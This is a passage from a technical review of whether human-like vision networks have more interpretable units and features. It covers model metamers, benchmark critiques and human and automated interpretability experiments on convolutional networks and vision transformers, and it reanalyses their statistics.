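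The researchers recorded a layer's activations for a photograph, for example of a dog. Keeping the network's weights fixed, they then adjusted the pixels of a random noise image until it produced nearly the same activations in that layer. Later layers receive only this layer's output, so their activations match too, and the network again classifies the image as a dog. The researchers kept an image only if the network classified it the same way as the photograph and the activations matched much more closely than those of random pairs of photographs.

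About 20 people in each experiment then sorted the images into 16 categories. A metamer only had to be recognisable as the same kind of object as the photograph, not indistinguishable from it. If the network discards only differences that don't affect how people name objects, its metamers of a dog should still look like a dog.

Metamers from early layers looked much like the original photographs. Those from late layers often looked like noise, and people were close to chance at naming them. This held for all ten networks trained with labels in the main comparisons, including five trained on larger datasets. Metamers from self-supervised networks were little easier to recognise, and training on stylised pictures, which raises shape bias, did not help either. Adversarial training made metamers much easier to recognise, but those from late layers were still harder to recognise than ordinary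 photographs.

The usual benchmarks do not reveal these failures. Across 26 networks, accuracy on the model-vs-human pictures was not significantly correlated with how well people recognised metamers from the last layer (correlation −0.17). This comparison measured accuracy rather than shared mistakes, so metamer recognition could still be related to kappa. The networks' scores for predicting brain activity were also not significantly related to metamer recognition after correction for multiple tests.

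Other networks also failed to recognise most late-layer metamers, and the ones they did recognise tended to be ones people recognised too. Much of what a network ignores is therefore peculiar to that network, even if its decisions on ordinary pictures match those of others. People might also have such peculiarities, but nobody can record enough of a person's brain activity to make metamers for that person. Feather and colleagues reply that the networks' peculiarities aren't inevitable, because changes in training and architecture reduced them.

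Passing the test proves little on its own, because a program that copies its input would also pass, since its only metamers are the original pictures. Failing is more informative. It also matters for interpretability, because if a noise-like image can produce the same activations as a photograph across a whole layer, the example photographs that experimenters use to explain a unit cannot show everything the unit responds to.

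### Prediction or controlled experiments

Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues (2022) make a more general objection to benchmarks in *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision*. Most benchmarks use pictures that differ in shape, colour, texture, size and other ways at once, then reduce a model's predictions to an average. As in the earlier example of a cat's outline and fur, we can't tell from the score whether the model used the same feature as people.

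They compare this to using a digital clock to predict the time on a mechanical clock: the prediction can be perfect, but we learn nothing about the gears. They argue that to learn about mechanisms, researchers should change one property at a time and check whether a model responds as people do. They criticise Brain-Score for averaging over the conditions of exactly such experiments, including those behind model-vs-human.

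Defenders of benchmarks reply that the critics offer no better model and that studying one phenomenon at a time would fragment the field. They would rather keep adding human comparisons to a shared public benchmark. Bowers and colleagues point to psychological models that explain many experimental results, but concede that these models cannot identify objects in ordinary photographs. In *Deep neural networks are not a single hypothesis*, Golan, Taylor and colleagues (2023) describe networks as a language for expressing computational hypotheses. On that view, a network's failure in an experiment is evidence against that network, not against neural networks in general.

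The objection is right about averages, but it applies less to the underlying data. Model-vs-human reports separate results for each set of pictures, and its cue-conflict images deliberately pair one object's shape with another's texture. Adding more controlled experiments to a benchmark would answer much of the criticism, if researchers examine each condition separately before combining the results into a rank.

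Controversial stimuli and metamers can show that a network differs from people without showing which feature is responsible, so they don't fully meet the demand for controlled experiments. But because researchers don't have to guess the feature beforehand, these stimuli can reveal a difference that no one thought to look for. A controlled experiment can then test what causes it.

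## Nine networks: human-likeness against the interpretability of single units

Metamers show what a network ignores, but they don't measure how well people can tell what its individual units respond to. In 2023 Zimmermann and colleagues measured this in nine networks and compared the results with the networks' mean ranks on model-vs-human. The comparison directly tests the hypothesis that networks with human-like decisions have parts people can understand.

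### One trial of the two-choice task

Suppose a unit responds to feathers. A participant sees nine reference photographs on the right of the screen that activate the unit strongly, most of them of birds, and nine on the left that activate it very weakly, perhaps of trucks and kitchens. Two query photographs appear between the groups, one that activates the unit strongly and one that activates it very weakly. The participant picks the query that fits the right-hand group better, rates their confidence from 1 to 3, and learns whether the choice was correct. They don't need to know what a unit is, and nobody tells them to look for shapes or colours.

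To choose the photographs, the researchers ranked ImageNet's training pictures by how strongly they activated the unit. The top 180 were the references for 20 trials, and the next 20 were the queries. They chose the weakly activating pictures the same way from the bottom of the ranking, so all the photographs came from roughly the most extreme 0.02% at either end. They used about half of these trials and collected three answers to each, or 30 per unit.

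A second version of the task used synthetic references but kept photographs as the queries. To make each reference, a computer started with random noise and repeatedly adjusted the pixels to raise the unit's activation, a technique called feature visualisation. In principle, this isolates what activates the unit, whereas photographs of birds also contain beaks, claws and sky. Existing software was tuned for one network, GoogLeNet, so the researchers adjusted the settings separately for each unit. They found no method they trusted for vision transformers, so this version covered only seven networks.

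### The networks and the answers

The nine networks differed in size, design, training data and adversarial training. The last column of the table shows whether units in later layers were easier to interpret. It gives the rank correlation between a layer's depth and its average score in the version with photographs.

| Network | Reason for including it | Correlation with depth |
|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | Oldest and smallest, 6.8 million weights | 0.28 |
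| ResNet-50 | Standard for comparison | 0.16 |
| WideResNet-50 | More units per layer | −0.16 |
| DenseNet-201 | More layers | 0.17 |
| Robust ResNet-50 | Adversarial training | 0.09 |
| CLIP ResNet-50 | 400 million captioned pictures | 0.39 |
| ViT-B | Vision transformer | 0.26 |
| CLIP ViT-B | Transformer with 400 million captioned pictures | 0.64 |
| ConvNeXt-B | Modern convolutional network, 89 million weights | −0.09 |

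The researchers drew 84 units from each network by picking a layer at random and then a unit within it. Choosing directly from all the units would have favoured later layers, which usually have more units. The published data contain a few more units than this, 767 in total.

The participants were experienced workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each completed at least five practice trials, 40 real trials and five very easy trials that served as attention checks. The researchers rejected people who failed two or more of these checks, took less than 135 seconds or more than 2,500, or chose the same position on the screen more than 90% of the time, among other signs of carelessness. They kept recruiting until 63 people had passed for each network and version of the task, which gave the planned 30 answers for each of the 84 units.

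Of 133,310 responses, 76,000 passed every check. The researchers rejected the other 43%, 10,570 of them only because the person had already taken part. Careless answers would have pulled every network's score towards 50%, so the filter probably raised the scores overall. It probably didn't favour any one network, since the same rules applied to all nine.

### About 80% correct for every network

With photographs as references, people chose correctly about 80% of the time for every network, and most differences between networks were not statistically significant. GoogLeNet scored higher than either ConvNeXt or the vision transformer, though it is almost a decade older. Scores were clearly lower with synthetic references for every network that had them.

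Interpretability did not improve with human-likeness. The networks' accuracy on ImageNet ranged from about 60% to 85%. Accuracy had no visible relation to interpretability when the references were photographs, but more accurate networks were harder to interpret when the references were synthetic. Zimmermann and colleagues report similar results for mean rank. Their plot shows mean ranks on a scale from 1 to 9, so they apparently ranked the nine networks against one another, not against the benchmark's original 52 models.

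One comparison gives the hypothesis some support. Adversarial training substantially raised ResNet-50's score with synthetic references, and the robust network significantly outperformed all the others except GoogLeNet. In the 2021 benchmark, strong adversarial training also brought ResNet-50's mistakes closer to people's, though it barely changed the network's mean rank. But the robust network had no such advantage when the references were photographs, so a likelier explanation is that adversarial training makes the synthetic images clearer. Changing the pixels to activate a unit in an ordinary network tends to produce patterns that mean nothing to people, and adversarial training makes the network respond less to such patterns.

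### Less extreme pictures

The score of 80%, which suggests that people understand the units fairly well, covers only pictures that activate a unit exceptionally strongly or weakly. The researchers therefore repeated the experiment for ResNet-50 and CLIP ResNet-50 with the same references but less extreme queries, taken from the 99th, 95th or 85th percentile of a unit's activations and from the matching percentiles at the weak end. Scores fell sharply at the 99th percentile and further as the queries became less extreme. With synthetic references, people were already close to guessing at the 99th percentile. Units that were easy to interpret in the original task were not always easy to interpret with less extreme queries.

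The change to the 99th percentile is larger than Zimmermann and colleagues suggest when they call it small. The original queries were among the top 200 pictures for a unit, whereas about 13,000 of ImageNet's 1.3 million training pictures activate a unit more strongly than a picture at the 99th percentile. The drop still matters, because a network also uses a unit's moderate activations to classify pictures.

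The harder task would be unfair if moderately and extremely activating pictures activated the unit for different reasons. To check, the researchers plotted the activations of 15 units from GoogLeNet and found one smooth peak for each, with no separate group of extreme values. This is only weak evidence that the task was fair, because a unit that responds to several unrelated things can also produce a single smooth peak, and GoogLeNet was not one of the two networks in the harder task.

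The null result applies only to extreme pictures. The harder task included only two networks, so we can't tell whether more human-like networks would have an advantage there.

### What nine networks could miss

Zimmermann and colleagues designed the experiment to compare pairs of networks. In a pilot with members of their laboratory, GoogLeNet and the robust ResNet-50 differed by 10 percentage points, and the standard deviation between units was about 15 points. They decided that a difference of 10 points would matter in practice and calculated that they needed about 86 units per network to detect it. But testing many units per network does little to reveal a trend across only nine networks.

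The data therefore provide little evidence about how closely interpretability follows human-likeness. Even if the measured correlation were exactly zero, the 95% confidence interval for the true one would run from about −0.66 to 0.66. If the true correlation were 0.5, the measured one would be statistically significant in only about a quarter of studies this size. The true correlation would have to be about 0.8 for that share to reach four in five.

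Noise makes a relation even harder to detect. With 84 units whose scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, a network's average score has a standard error of about 1.6 points. If the true averages had a standard deviation of 2 points, about 40% of the variation in the measured averages would be noise. A true correlation of 0.6 would then appear as about 0.46, and errors in the mean ranks would tend to lower it further.

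The data are more informative about the size of any change in interpretability. If the mean ranks are spread evenly from 1 to 9 and the choice of units is the only source of error, a straight line fitted to the nine networks would estimate the difference between the most and least human-like with a standard error of 1.7 points. The fit would almost certainly detect a true difference of 10 points and would usually detect one of 5 or 6, but it would usually miss one of 2 or 3. Other differences between the networks make the real experiment somewhat less sensitive. The experiment is therefore good evidence against a large benefit from human-like decisions, but it can't exclude a small one, even if it is very regular.

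The researchers could have reduced the noise by spreading the same number of answers over more units. In a pilot with 80 units of another network, Colin and colleagues found that testing more units made a network's average more precise than collecting extra answers about each unit did. If the figures above are right, three answers for each of 840 units would have cut the standard error from 1.6 points to about 0.9.

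The mean rank also tests the hypothesis only indirectly, because it depends so heavily on accuracy. Plotting interpretability against kappa alone would have been a more direct but noisy test.

The interpretability score may average over the wrong units too. If a network decides like people because it relies on similar features, those features should be clearest in the units that most influence its decisions. The researchers weighted every sampled unit equally, regardless of its influence or layer. This could matter for the two CLIP networks, the only ones whose later layers were significantly easier to interpret. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that training on very large datasets may make later layers clearer and earlier ones less clear, which an average over all layers would hide.

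### Replacing the participants with a program

Human answers are too expensive for a much larger study. GoogLeNet alone has about 7,000 units, and the 2023 researchers estimated that testing them all would take more than 200,000 answers and cost about $25,000. *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) replaced the participants with a program that solves the same trials.

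The program uses DreamSim, a measure of how alike two pictures look, which its developers fitted to human judgements. For each query, the program calculates the average similarity to the strongly activating references minus the average similarity to the weakly activating ones. If this difference is *d₊* for the strongly activating query and *d₋* for the other, the estimated probability of a correct choice is

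*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(*d₊* − *d₋*)))

The constant α sets how quickly the probability approaches 1, and the researchers fitted it to 5% of the units that people had judged. Suppose the strongly activating query has a similarity of 0.60 to the strongly activating references and 0.30 to the weakly activating ones, so *d₊* is 0.30. The weakly activating query has similarities of 0.35 and 0.45, so *d₋* is −0.10. If α is 5, *p* is about 0.88. A unit's machine interpretability score is the average of *p* over 20 trials.

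The program's scores matched human results well. For individual units, their correlation with people's scores was 0.80, close to the maximum of 0.82 that the noise in the human answers allows. For whole networks, the correlation was 0.98, but this figure overstates the program's accuracy. It comes from 14 experimental conditions, because two of the nine networks appear in several settings. If these settings include the harder tasks, as seems likely, much of the agreement reflects the large drop in scores between easy and hard trials, which is little evidence of how well the program separates networks that all score about 80%.

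A further experiment tested the program's predictions on units that people had not yet judged. The researchers used the program to find the 42 highest-scoring and 42 lowest-scoring units in both GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, then ran the original task with 236 participants. People did best on the high-scoring units, worst on the low-scoring ones, and in between on randomly chosen units.

### What 835 networks changed

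The program scored more than 70 million units in 835 networks, which would have cost over a billion dollars with human participants. Brendel Group's project page, *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, describes the earlier comparison as a "noisy average over a few units". The networks' average scores still differed little, ranging from about 0.80 to 0.91.

GoogLeNet had the most interpretable units in 2023, but the researchers had drawn them only from the last layers of its building blocks, which might have favoured it. The 2024 comparison covered nearly all layers, and GoogLeNet still ranked highest. The CLIP vision transformer had the lowest interpretability score of the original nine networks, although a similar CLIP model had the best mean rank in the 2021 benchmark of human-likeness.

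Across the 835 networks, more accurate networks had lower interpretability scores, with a correlation of about −0.5. In 2023, with photographs as references, there was no visible relation between accuracy and interpretability. If the true correlation is about −0.5, a study of nine networks would miss it more often than not, so the concern about sample size is a practical one. However, many of the 835 networks are closely related and don't count as independent evidence.

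The 2024 study compared interpretability with accuracy but not with mean rank or kappa, so the hypothesis about human-like decisions has not been tested on the same scale. Because interpretability correlated negatively with accuracy, a better mean rank is unlikely to bring clearer units when it comes only from higher accuracy.

Most of the difference between networks came from their worst units. The best units scored around 0.95 in nearly every network, but some networks had a distinct group of units that scored only slightly above 0.5. An average over 84 units therefore depends partly on how many of these low-scoring units happen to be in the sample.

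Zimmermann and colleagues also followed a ResNet-50 through training. Its average score rose to about 0.93 after one pass through the training pictures, then fell as the network became more accurate. They suspect that a network first learns simple features, such as colours, and later replaces them with more complex ones. If so, a high score may mean only that a unit's feature is simple. People easily recognise a patch of blue, but a network that labels a picture "fish" whenever it contains one does not decide as people do.

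The results on superposition were mixed. Wider convolutional and linear layers tended to have higher scores, as we would expect if having more units reduces the need for features to share them, though wider layers may also differ in other ways. But in a first, exploratory test, features from sparse autoencoders did not score systematically higher than the original units. This gives no evidence that the 2023 study missed a relation by measuring single units, but it can't rule this out, because the test did not compare networks that differed in human-likeness.

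### Guessing by elimination

In 2026 Colin and colleagues objected that people can solve a trial without understanding what activates the unit. In their example, the weakly activating references make it clear that the unit does not respond to corn, so a participant can reject the query that shows corn and choose the other.

To measure how much this helps, they replaced the strongly activating references with photographs that ranked about 25,000th out of 50,000 by how strongly they activated the unit. These contain little or no information about the unit's feature, so people who relied on understanding the feature should have been right half the time. The 62 people tested on ResNet-50 were right in 60.0% of 2,480 trials, and the 46 tested on ViT-B/32, the vision transformer from the 2023 study, were right in 53.6% of 1,840 trials.

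Colin and colleagues treat these percentages as baselines and subtract them from the 2023 scores, which reverses the order of the two networks. One could instead divide each gain over the baseline by the largest gain possible, as kappa does for chance agreement. This suits tasks where people solve some trials by elimination and need to understand the unit only in the rest.

| | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/32 |
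|---|---|---|
| Score in 2023 | 83% | 80% |
| Score with uninformative references | 60.0% | 53.6% |
| Gain over the baseline | 23.0 points | 26.4 points |
| Gain as a share of the largest possible | 0.58 | 0.57 |

By this calculation, the two networks are practically equal. Simply subtracting the baselines puts the vision transformer ahead by 3.4 points, but the standard error is almost 3 points, so that reversal is also uncertain. The criticism shows that the original order is unreliable, but it doesn't establish the opposite order.

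The criticism also makes the null result less certain. The two baselines differ by more than 6 points, while the original scores differ by only 3. If all nine networks scored 80% and their baselines ranged from 50% to 60%, their gains would range from 20 to 30 points, a spread as large as the difference the researchers considered practically relevant. Equal scores could then hide a benefit of human-like decisions if the more human-like networks had lower baselines. Measurements of two networks are too few to show whether they do, so the criticism doesn't support the hypothesis.

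The automated score has the same weakness, because the program can also choose correctly by elimination. Suppose we replace the strongly activating references in the earlier example with neutral pictures that have a similarity of 0.30 to both queries. Then *d₊* is 0 and *d₋* is −0.15, and the program still gives the correct choice a probability of 0.68. Researchers could easily investigate this problem by running the program with uninformative references to estimate a baseline for each of the nine networks, then checking whether the more human-like ones have lower baselines.

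## Six vision transformers: which kinds of similarity go with interpretable features

The 2023 study tested single units, but a network may spread a feature over many units. People could also solve the study's two-choice task by elimination. In May 2026, Colin and colleagues tried to avoid both problems. They used sparse autoencoders to extract features from six vision transformers, then asked people to point to each feature in a new picture or describe it in words. They also used several measures of resemblance to people to check whether more human-like models have features that are easier to understand. Some of these measures correlated strongly with interpretability, but six models are too few to establish a relation.

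### How a sparse autoencoder separates features

In superposition, each feature has its own direction across several units, and features share units. This would explain why some units respond to unrelated things. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a unit that responds to both cellphones and rulers.

Suppose a layer has two units and encodes three features. A wheel gives activations of (1, 0), fur gives (0, 1) and grass gives (0.7, 0.7). The first unit then responds to both wheels and grass, which will confuse a person who inspects only that unit. Activations of (0.7, 0.7) could come from grass alone, or from a wheel and fur each at 70% strength. The arrangement still works if most pictures contain only a few of the features, because grass alone is then the better guess.

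A sparse autoencoder learns to make such guesses. Its encoder turns a layer's activations, *x*, into a list of feature strengths, *z*, most of which are zero. Its decoder then tries to rebuild the activations from that list:

*z* = σ(*W*ₑ(*x* − *b*)) and *x̂* = *W*_d *z* + *b*

Here *W*ₑ and *W*_d are weight matrices, *b* is an offset, and σ sets most of the strengths to zero. Each column of *W*_d is the direction of one feature. Training adjusts the weights to bring *x̂* as close to *x* as possible while keeping few features active. In the example, strengths of (0, 0, 1) and (0.7, 0.7, 0) for wheel, fur and grass both rebuild the activations, but the first has only one active feature.

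The autoencoder learns its features without labels, so researchers have to work out afterwards what each one means. *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models* (Stevens, Chao and colleagues, 2025) describes a CLIP feature that responds to Rio de Janeiro, the Brazilian flag and the pavement pattern of Copacabana beach, but not to Machu Picchu or the Argentine flag. The closest feature it reports in DINOv2, which was trained on images without text, also responded to the Brazilian pictures, but the ImageNet photographs that activated it most were of lamps.

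Experiments with people give some support for studying such features instead of units. In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) tested 481 people on two convolutional networks, using a related dictionary method. People recognised what the dictionary features had in common more reliably than they did for units, especially in deeper layers. The dictionary features also showed that ResNet-50 was more interpretable than VGG-16. Units did not show this difference, because ResNet-50 had more superposition. Superposition could also have hidden differences among the nine networks tested in 2023.

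### Choosing comparable features

Two of the six models, ViT-S and ViT-B, learned from labelled pictures. The other four are foundation models, which developers adapt to many different tasks. DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned from pictures alone, and CLIP and SigLIP from pictures paired with text. ViT-S is smaller than the other five, which are all about the same size.

A vision transformer divides a picture into patches and computes activations for each patch. Colin and colleagues trained an autoencoder for each model on its last-layer activations for ImageNet's 1.28 million training pictures. Each autoencoder represented a patch with 38 features from a dictionary of 7,680, or 3,840 for ViT-S.

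The researchers selected features that mattered for the models' decisions, rather than sampling at random as in 2023. They trained a simple read-out on each model to classify ImageNet pictures, then took one picture from each of 559 broad categories. For each picture, they selected the three features that contributed most to the model's prediction, which gave 1,677 trials per model. Some features came up for several pictures, so the number of different features ranged from 545 for CLIP to 1,305 for ViT-B.

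For each feature, participants saw a synthetic image that activated it strongly, nine photographs that did the same, and heatmaps that showed where in those photographs the feature responded.

### Pointing to a feature

The first task measures localizability, or how well people can predict where a feature responds. Participants see a new picture and click where they expect to find the feature. The researchers compare the click with the picture's heatmap, which participants don't see.

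A feature that responds to a dog's snout has high heatmap values in a small area, while one that responds to grass may have them across half the picture. The score tries to allow for this. Let *p* be the share of pixels whose heatmap value is no higher than that of the clicked pixel, and *p*_μ the share whose value is no higher than the average. The score is

*s* = 0.5 × *p* / *p*_μ, if *p* is below *p*_μ

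*s* = 0.5 + 0.5 × (*p* − *p*_μ) / (1 − *p*_μ), otherwise

Suppose 70% of the pixels in a picture of a dog are below the average value for the snout feature, so *p*_μ is 0.70. A click near the tip of the snout lands on a pixel with a higher value than 94% of the pixels, so it scores 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.24/0.30, or 0.90. A click on an ear, at the 35th percentile, scores 0.5 × 0.35/0.70, or 0.25.

Colin and colleagues call 0.5 the chance level because it corresponds to the average heatmap value. However, random clicks would average 0.75 − 0.5*p*_μ, which is 0.40 in this example and 0.50 for a feature spread so widely that *p*_μ is 0.50. The score is therefore not perfectly comparable across features, and it slightly penalises those confined to a small area.

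### Describing a feature

The second task measures semanticity, or how well people can say what a feature represents. Participants write a short description and rate their confidence from 1 to 5. The two tasks could give different results. For example, people might easily name the Brazil feature but struggle to predict which part of a street in Rio activates it.

The researchers scored the descriptions for plausibility and agreement. To score plausibility, they used CLIP to convert each description and the relevant parts of the nine photographs into lists of numbers, then measured how similar the lists were. Mismatched descriptions and photographs have an average similarity of 0.19. To score agreement, they used a language model to compare different people's descriptions of the same feature. Agreement alone would not be enough, because everyone might make the same mistake.

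### Supervised models had more interpretable features

The analysis used about 13,400 responses from the 377 participants who passed the quality checks. The table gives median scores for localizability (as percentages), plausibility and agreement, along with average confidence.

| Model | Learned from | Localizability | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | Labelled pictures | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
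| ViT-B | Labelled pictures | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | Pictures alone | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | Pictures alone | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | Pictures and text | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | Pictures and text | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

ViT-B scored higher than all four foundation models on localizability, plausibility and agreement. The three scores also ranked the models similarly, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.84 between them, although the tasks were very different.

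People's confidence did not match their success. They were most confident about DINOv2, which had the lowest localizability and agreement and the second-lowest plausibility. In 2023, Zimmermann and colleagues found that more confident answers were usually correct more often when the references were photographs. Both results can hold because people can be more confident in their better answers within each model and still be too confident about one model overall. Asking people whether they understand a model's features is therefore a poor way to compare models.

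The size of ViT-B's lead depends on the heatmap method. When the researchers scored the same clicks against heatmaps from a second method, its lead over DINOv3 fell from 6.4 points to 1.4, and ViT-S dropped below both DINOv3 and CLIP. The choice of features may also favour the supervised models. These models learned from category labels, and the researchers selected features by their importance for sorting pictures into ImageNet's categories. Foundation models may have features that are clear to people but matter more for other tasks.

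An automated test produced a different order. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) gave a language model captions of picture patches and a feature's activations on them. It generated a possible description of what the feature represented and used that description to predict the feature's activations on other patches. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations. Across three datasets and three types of autoencoder, DINOv2 had a higher average score than a standard vision transformer in eight of nine comparisons.

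The human experiment is better evidence, because Chiaburu and colleagues checked their automated score against people on only 14 pictures (correlation 0.62) and used much smaller datasets. Still, the conflict suggests the models' ranking may depend on the autoencoder and the task. Chiaburu and colleagues also found that most common measures of an autoencoder's quality correlated weakly with one another, and none correlated strongly with their automated score. An autoencoder can rebuild activations accurately from a few features and still produce features that people don't understand.

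### Attention, fine similarity and coarse similarity

Colin and colleagues compared the models with people in three ways. The first was whether a model relies on the same regions of a picture that people attend to. The second was fine-grained similarity, which concerns small differences, such as how alike two species of butterfly look. The third was coarse-grained similarity, which concerns broad categories, such as whether a buffalo is more like a spider than like grass.

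They measured fine similarity with NIGHTS, the human judgements used to train DreamSim, and coarse similarity with the THINGS odd-one-out data. A third dataset, Levels, covers both kinds and an intermediate kind, where two pictures show the same category and a third shows a different one. The table gives the correlations they report between these measures and interpretability. It also includes locality, which is how far a feature's response is confined to a small part of the picture.

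| Property of the model | Localizability | Plausibility | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attended regions | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| Fine similarity, NIGHTS | −0.41 | −0.47 | −0.33 |
| Fine similarity, Levels | 0.20 | 0.26 | −0.06 |
| Intermediate similarity, Levels | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.42 |
| Coarse similarity, Levels | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Coarse similarity, THINGS | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Locality | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.82 |

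(The last THINGS value appears to be a mistake. The study gives the same figure for plausibility, and the published scores yield only 0.58 for agreement.)

The researchers conclude that interpretable features come from organising the world into the same broad categories as people do, not from noticing the same fine detail. This is plausible because a feature that responds to many kinds of animal is easy to recognise and name, while one that combines buffaloes with patches of grass is not. The attention result also makes sense, because a model can attend to the same regions as people without having understandable features.

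The models also have more room to improve on coarse similarity. They matched between 41% and 51% of people's THINGS choices, while other people's majority choice predicted 67.8% in the earlier study of the same task. On NIGHTS, the models differed by only about four percentage points, which makes a relation hard to detect, so the results don't show that fine similarity is irrelevant. For localizability, the 95% confidence interval around the NIGHTS correlation is roughly −0.92 to 0.60.

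### What six models can show

Colin and colleagues describe their results as Spearman correlations, which depend only on how the models rank on each measure. Six models can be ranked in 720 orders, so we can calculate exactly how often a given correlation would occur by chance. The table compares this exact p-value with the usual approximation, which is unreliable for so few models.

| Spearman correlation | Orders at least this close to a given one | Exact two-sided p | Approximate p |
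|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.003 | 0 |
| 0.943 | 6 | 0.017 | 0.005 |
| 0.886 | 12 | 0.033 | 0.019 |
| 0.829 | 21 | 0.058 | 0.042 |
| 0.771 | 37 | 0.103 | 0.072 |

Without ties, a rank correlation must be at least 0.886 to be significant at the 5% level in an exact two-sided test. The reported correlation between THINGS and localizability is 0.84, so its p-value of 0.036 cannot come from such a test.

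The 0.84 seems to be a Pearson correlation, which uses the scores themselves rather than their ranks, because a Spearman correlation for six untied models cannot fall between 0.829 and 0.886. *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?*, a conference abstract by Colin, Oliver and Serre about the clicking task, labels the same number *r*, the usual symbol for Pearson's correlation. It also lists each model's THINGS score. These scores and the localizability scores from the full study give a Pearson correlation of 0.84 but a Spearman correlation of only 0.77, with an exact p of about 0.10.

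A Pearson correlation is a legitimate choice, but its p-value of 0.036 assumes that the scores roughly follow a bell curve, and six models are too few to check that. The 95% confidence interval is also very wide, from about 0.10 to 0.98.

Small changes can also alter the rank correlation considerably. CLIP is 0.1 points ahead of DINOv3 in localizability, so rounding DINOv3's score up to 80, as the abstract does, reverses their order. The two models also swapped places when the researchers kept only features that reappeared in a second autoencoder with different random starting values. This reversal lowers the Spearman correlation with THINGS from 0.77 to 0.60.

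Other properties of the models correlate with localizability about as strongly. The table shows both kinds of correlation, calculated from the published scores. Reconstruction quality is how accurately the autoencoder rebuilds a model's activations.

| Property | Pearson | Spearman |
|---|---|---|
| Coarse similarity, THINGS | 0.84 | 0.77 |
| Fine similarity, NIGHTS | −0.41 | −0.49 |
| ImageNet accuracy | −0.48 | −0.75 |
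| Reconstruction quality | −0.76 | −0.77 |

In terms of ranks, accuracy predicts lower localizability almost as strongly as THINGS predicts higher localizability, although Colin and colleagues emphasise that interpretability is unrelated to performance. Better reconstruction predicts lower localizability equally strongly. The autoencoders for ViT-S and ViT-B left more than a quarter of the variation in activations unexplained, compared with a tenth for SigLIP, so they may have missed the parts that people would have found hardest to understand. Colin and colleagues reply that ViT-S and ViT-B have nearly identical reconstruction quality but differ by 5.7 points in localizability, so reconstruction cannot be the whole explanation, though it may still be part of it.

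The study also tests 33 correlations, between eleven properties and three interpretability scores, so we would expect one or two to reach significance even if none of the relations were real. A strict correction would require a p-value below 0.0015, and only the correlation of 0.99 between locality and plausibility passes. This correction is too severe because the three interpretability scores overlap, but the THINGS results would also fail a milder one that counted only the eleven properties.

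The relation between THINGS and plausibility also depends on which model scores the descriptions. Colin and colleagues repeated the scoring with six other models that compare pictures and text. The median scores they published give Pearson correlations from 0.37 to 0.83, compared with 0.85 for the original scoring model. The lowest correlation comes from BLIP, which scored descriptions of CLIP's features much lower than descriptions of DINOv2's.

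Coarse similarity is therefore a promising but unproven predictor of interpretability. The results on Levels point in the same direction but are not significant. Testing more models would help more than recruiting more participants.

### Features confined to a small area

Locality has stronger support. Colin and colleagues measured it with the Hoyer index, which describes how concentrated a heatmap is:

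*H* = (√*n* − *L*₁/*L*₂) / (√*n* − 1)

Here *n* is the number of pixels, *L*₁ is the sum of their values, and *L*₂ is the square root of the sum of their squares. For a heatmap with four pixels, *H* is 1 if the values are (1, 0, 0, 0), 0.59 if they are (1, 1, 0, 0), and 0 if they are all equal. The index does not depend on the pixels' positions, so two active pixels give the same *H* whether they are next to each other or in opposite corners.

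To account for position, the researchers also measured how well the heatmaps compress, because a few solid patches take less storage than scattered dots. Models with more compressible heatmaps tended to have more interpretable features, but only the correlation with agreement was significant.

The locality results could be partly an artifact, because the same kind of heatmap is used to measure locality, explain features and score clicks. The scoring rule doesn't seem responsible, since it tends to give random clicks lower scores on concentrated features. Locality also correlated even more strongly with plausibility, which involves no clicking. A small highlighted area may simply make the explanation clearer, since participants can more easily tell what to look for when only a dog's snout is highlighted than when half the picture is.

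The 2023 study found no such relation among single units. Zimmermann and colleagues expected units with a clear local peak of activation to be easier to interpret, but the rank correlation between local contrast and interpretability ranged only from −0.24 to 0.14 in the convolutional networks. Rarely active units were not reliably easier to interpret either.

The two studies may be compatible, because the 2023 analysis compared units within a network, while the correlation of 0.91 is across the averages of six models. Models with more concentrated features could have higher average interpretability for another reason, such as how they were trained, even if concentration made no difference within any one model. Colin and colleagues have scores for hundreds of features in each model, so they could test this by correlating features' locality with their interpretability within each model.

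DINOv3's training encourages local features, which may explain why its localizability was 8.6 points higher than DINOv2's. But the two models also differ in other ways, so a fair test would compare two versions of one model that differ only in that part of the training.

### The missing measure

The study did not include error consistency among its eleven properties, so it doesn't test whether models that make human-like mistakes have more interpretable features. Similarity judgements are not a substitute, because the August 2026 comparison of models on four tasks found that a model can agree with people on one task but not on another.

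All six models are publicly available, and model-vs-human already contains the human answers, so researchers could measure the models' error consistency without recruiting anyone. The models' decisions would come from the read-outs that Colin and colleagues trained on ImageNet. But with only six models, even a real relation between error consistency and interpretability would probably go undetected unless the two rankings were almost identical.

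## Training networks to match human attention and similarity judgments

The six transformers differ in size, training pictures and objective, so a correlation across them cannot show that human-likeness makes features easier to understand. Something else, such as training on labelled pictures, might produce both. An intervention gives stronger evidence. Researchers train one network twice, the second time with an added pressure to respond as people do, and test whether people understand the second version's features better. If the versions differ in nothing else, the added pressure caused any improvement. Blurring the input would not work as the intervention because it leaves the units unchanged.

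Several teams have done the first half of this experiment by training networks to be more human-like, using data on where people look or which objects people find similar.

### Maps of what people find important

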